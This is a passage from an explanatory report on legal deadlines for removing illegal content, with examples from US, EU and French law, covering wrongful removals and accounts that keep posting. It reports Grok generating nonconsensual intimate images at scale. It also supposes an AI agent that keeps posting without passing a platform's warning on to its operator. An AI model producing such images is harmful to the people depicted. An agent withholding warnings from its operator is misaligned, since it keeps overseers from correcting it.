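The results suggest that the prospect of a federal law did not deter people on these sites. The data end in September 2025, almost eight months before the 48-hour deadline took effect, so they do not show that the deadline has failed. The study also cannot show what consistent removal would achieve, because Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that the sites were removing such images.

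### Wrongful removal

A platform can meet any deadline by deleting everything people report. The US Act encourages this because a missed deadline can cost $53,088, while good-faith removals carry no liability, according to LegisTrack. If deleting a harmless post loses the platform, say, $5 in business, deleting without checking is cheaper whenever the chance of a penalty for leaving the post up exceeds about one in 10,000. The Act also lacks the counter-notice process that lets people contest removals under copyright law.

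The EU's regulation on terrorist content has more safeguards. Users can challenge a removal order in court, and platforms must let them ask for their posts to be restored, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Regulation on addressing the dissemination of terrorist content online enters into force*. But the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found that moderation of such content can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny.

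France's Constitutional Council struck down the Loi Avia, which set a 24-hour removal deadline, on freedom of expression grounds. The Council reasoned that deciding whether a post is illegal often takes judgment, and that the deadline left platforms no time to wait for a court's decision.

It is hard to measure how often deadlines cause wrongful removals. Truong and colleagues cite a study of comments on Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden in 2023. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the comments that disappeared were legal, depending on the country and platform. But users deleted some of their own comments, and platforms also remove legal comments that break their rules. Even in Sweden, which had no law like Germany's, about 95% of the comments that disappeared were legal, so deadlines are probably not the main reason legal comments disappear.

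A short deadline is easier to defend for intimate images than for terrorist content. A moderator can usually recognize a nude picture and take the complainant's word that she didn't consent, and removing an image by mistake does little harm. A moderator needs more context to decide whether a video promotes a terrorist attack or reports on it. Truong and colleagues suggest showing unclear posts to fewer people until someone has reviewed them.

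### Accounts that keep posting

A deletion deadline applies to each post separately, so an account can keep publishing harmful material even if the platform meets every deadline. In February and March 2026, Grok was producing very roughly ten nonconsensual intimate images an hour. If victims had reported each one immediately and X had deleted it 48 hours later, about 480 would have been online at any time. A one-hour deadline would have reduced that to about ten, but victims would still have had to file about 240 reports a day.

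Some laws also require platforms to act against the account. US copyright law expects them to have a policy for terminating repeat infringers, which may be why X suspended the accounts in the copyright half of the audit. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post obviously illegal content, but only after a warning. A person may stop when warned, but an agent might keep posting without passing the warning on to its operator. If a platform waited a day after the warning before suspending an account that posts 100 times an hour, the account would publish another 2,400 posts.
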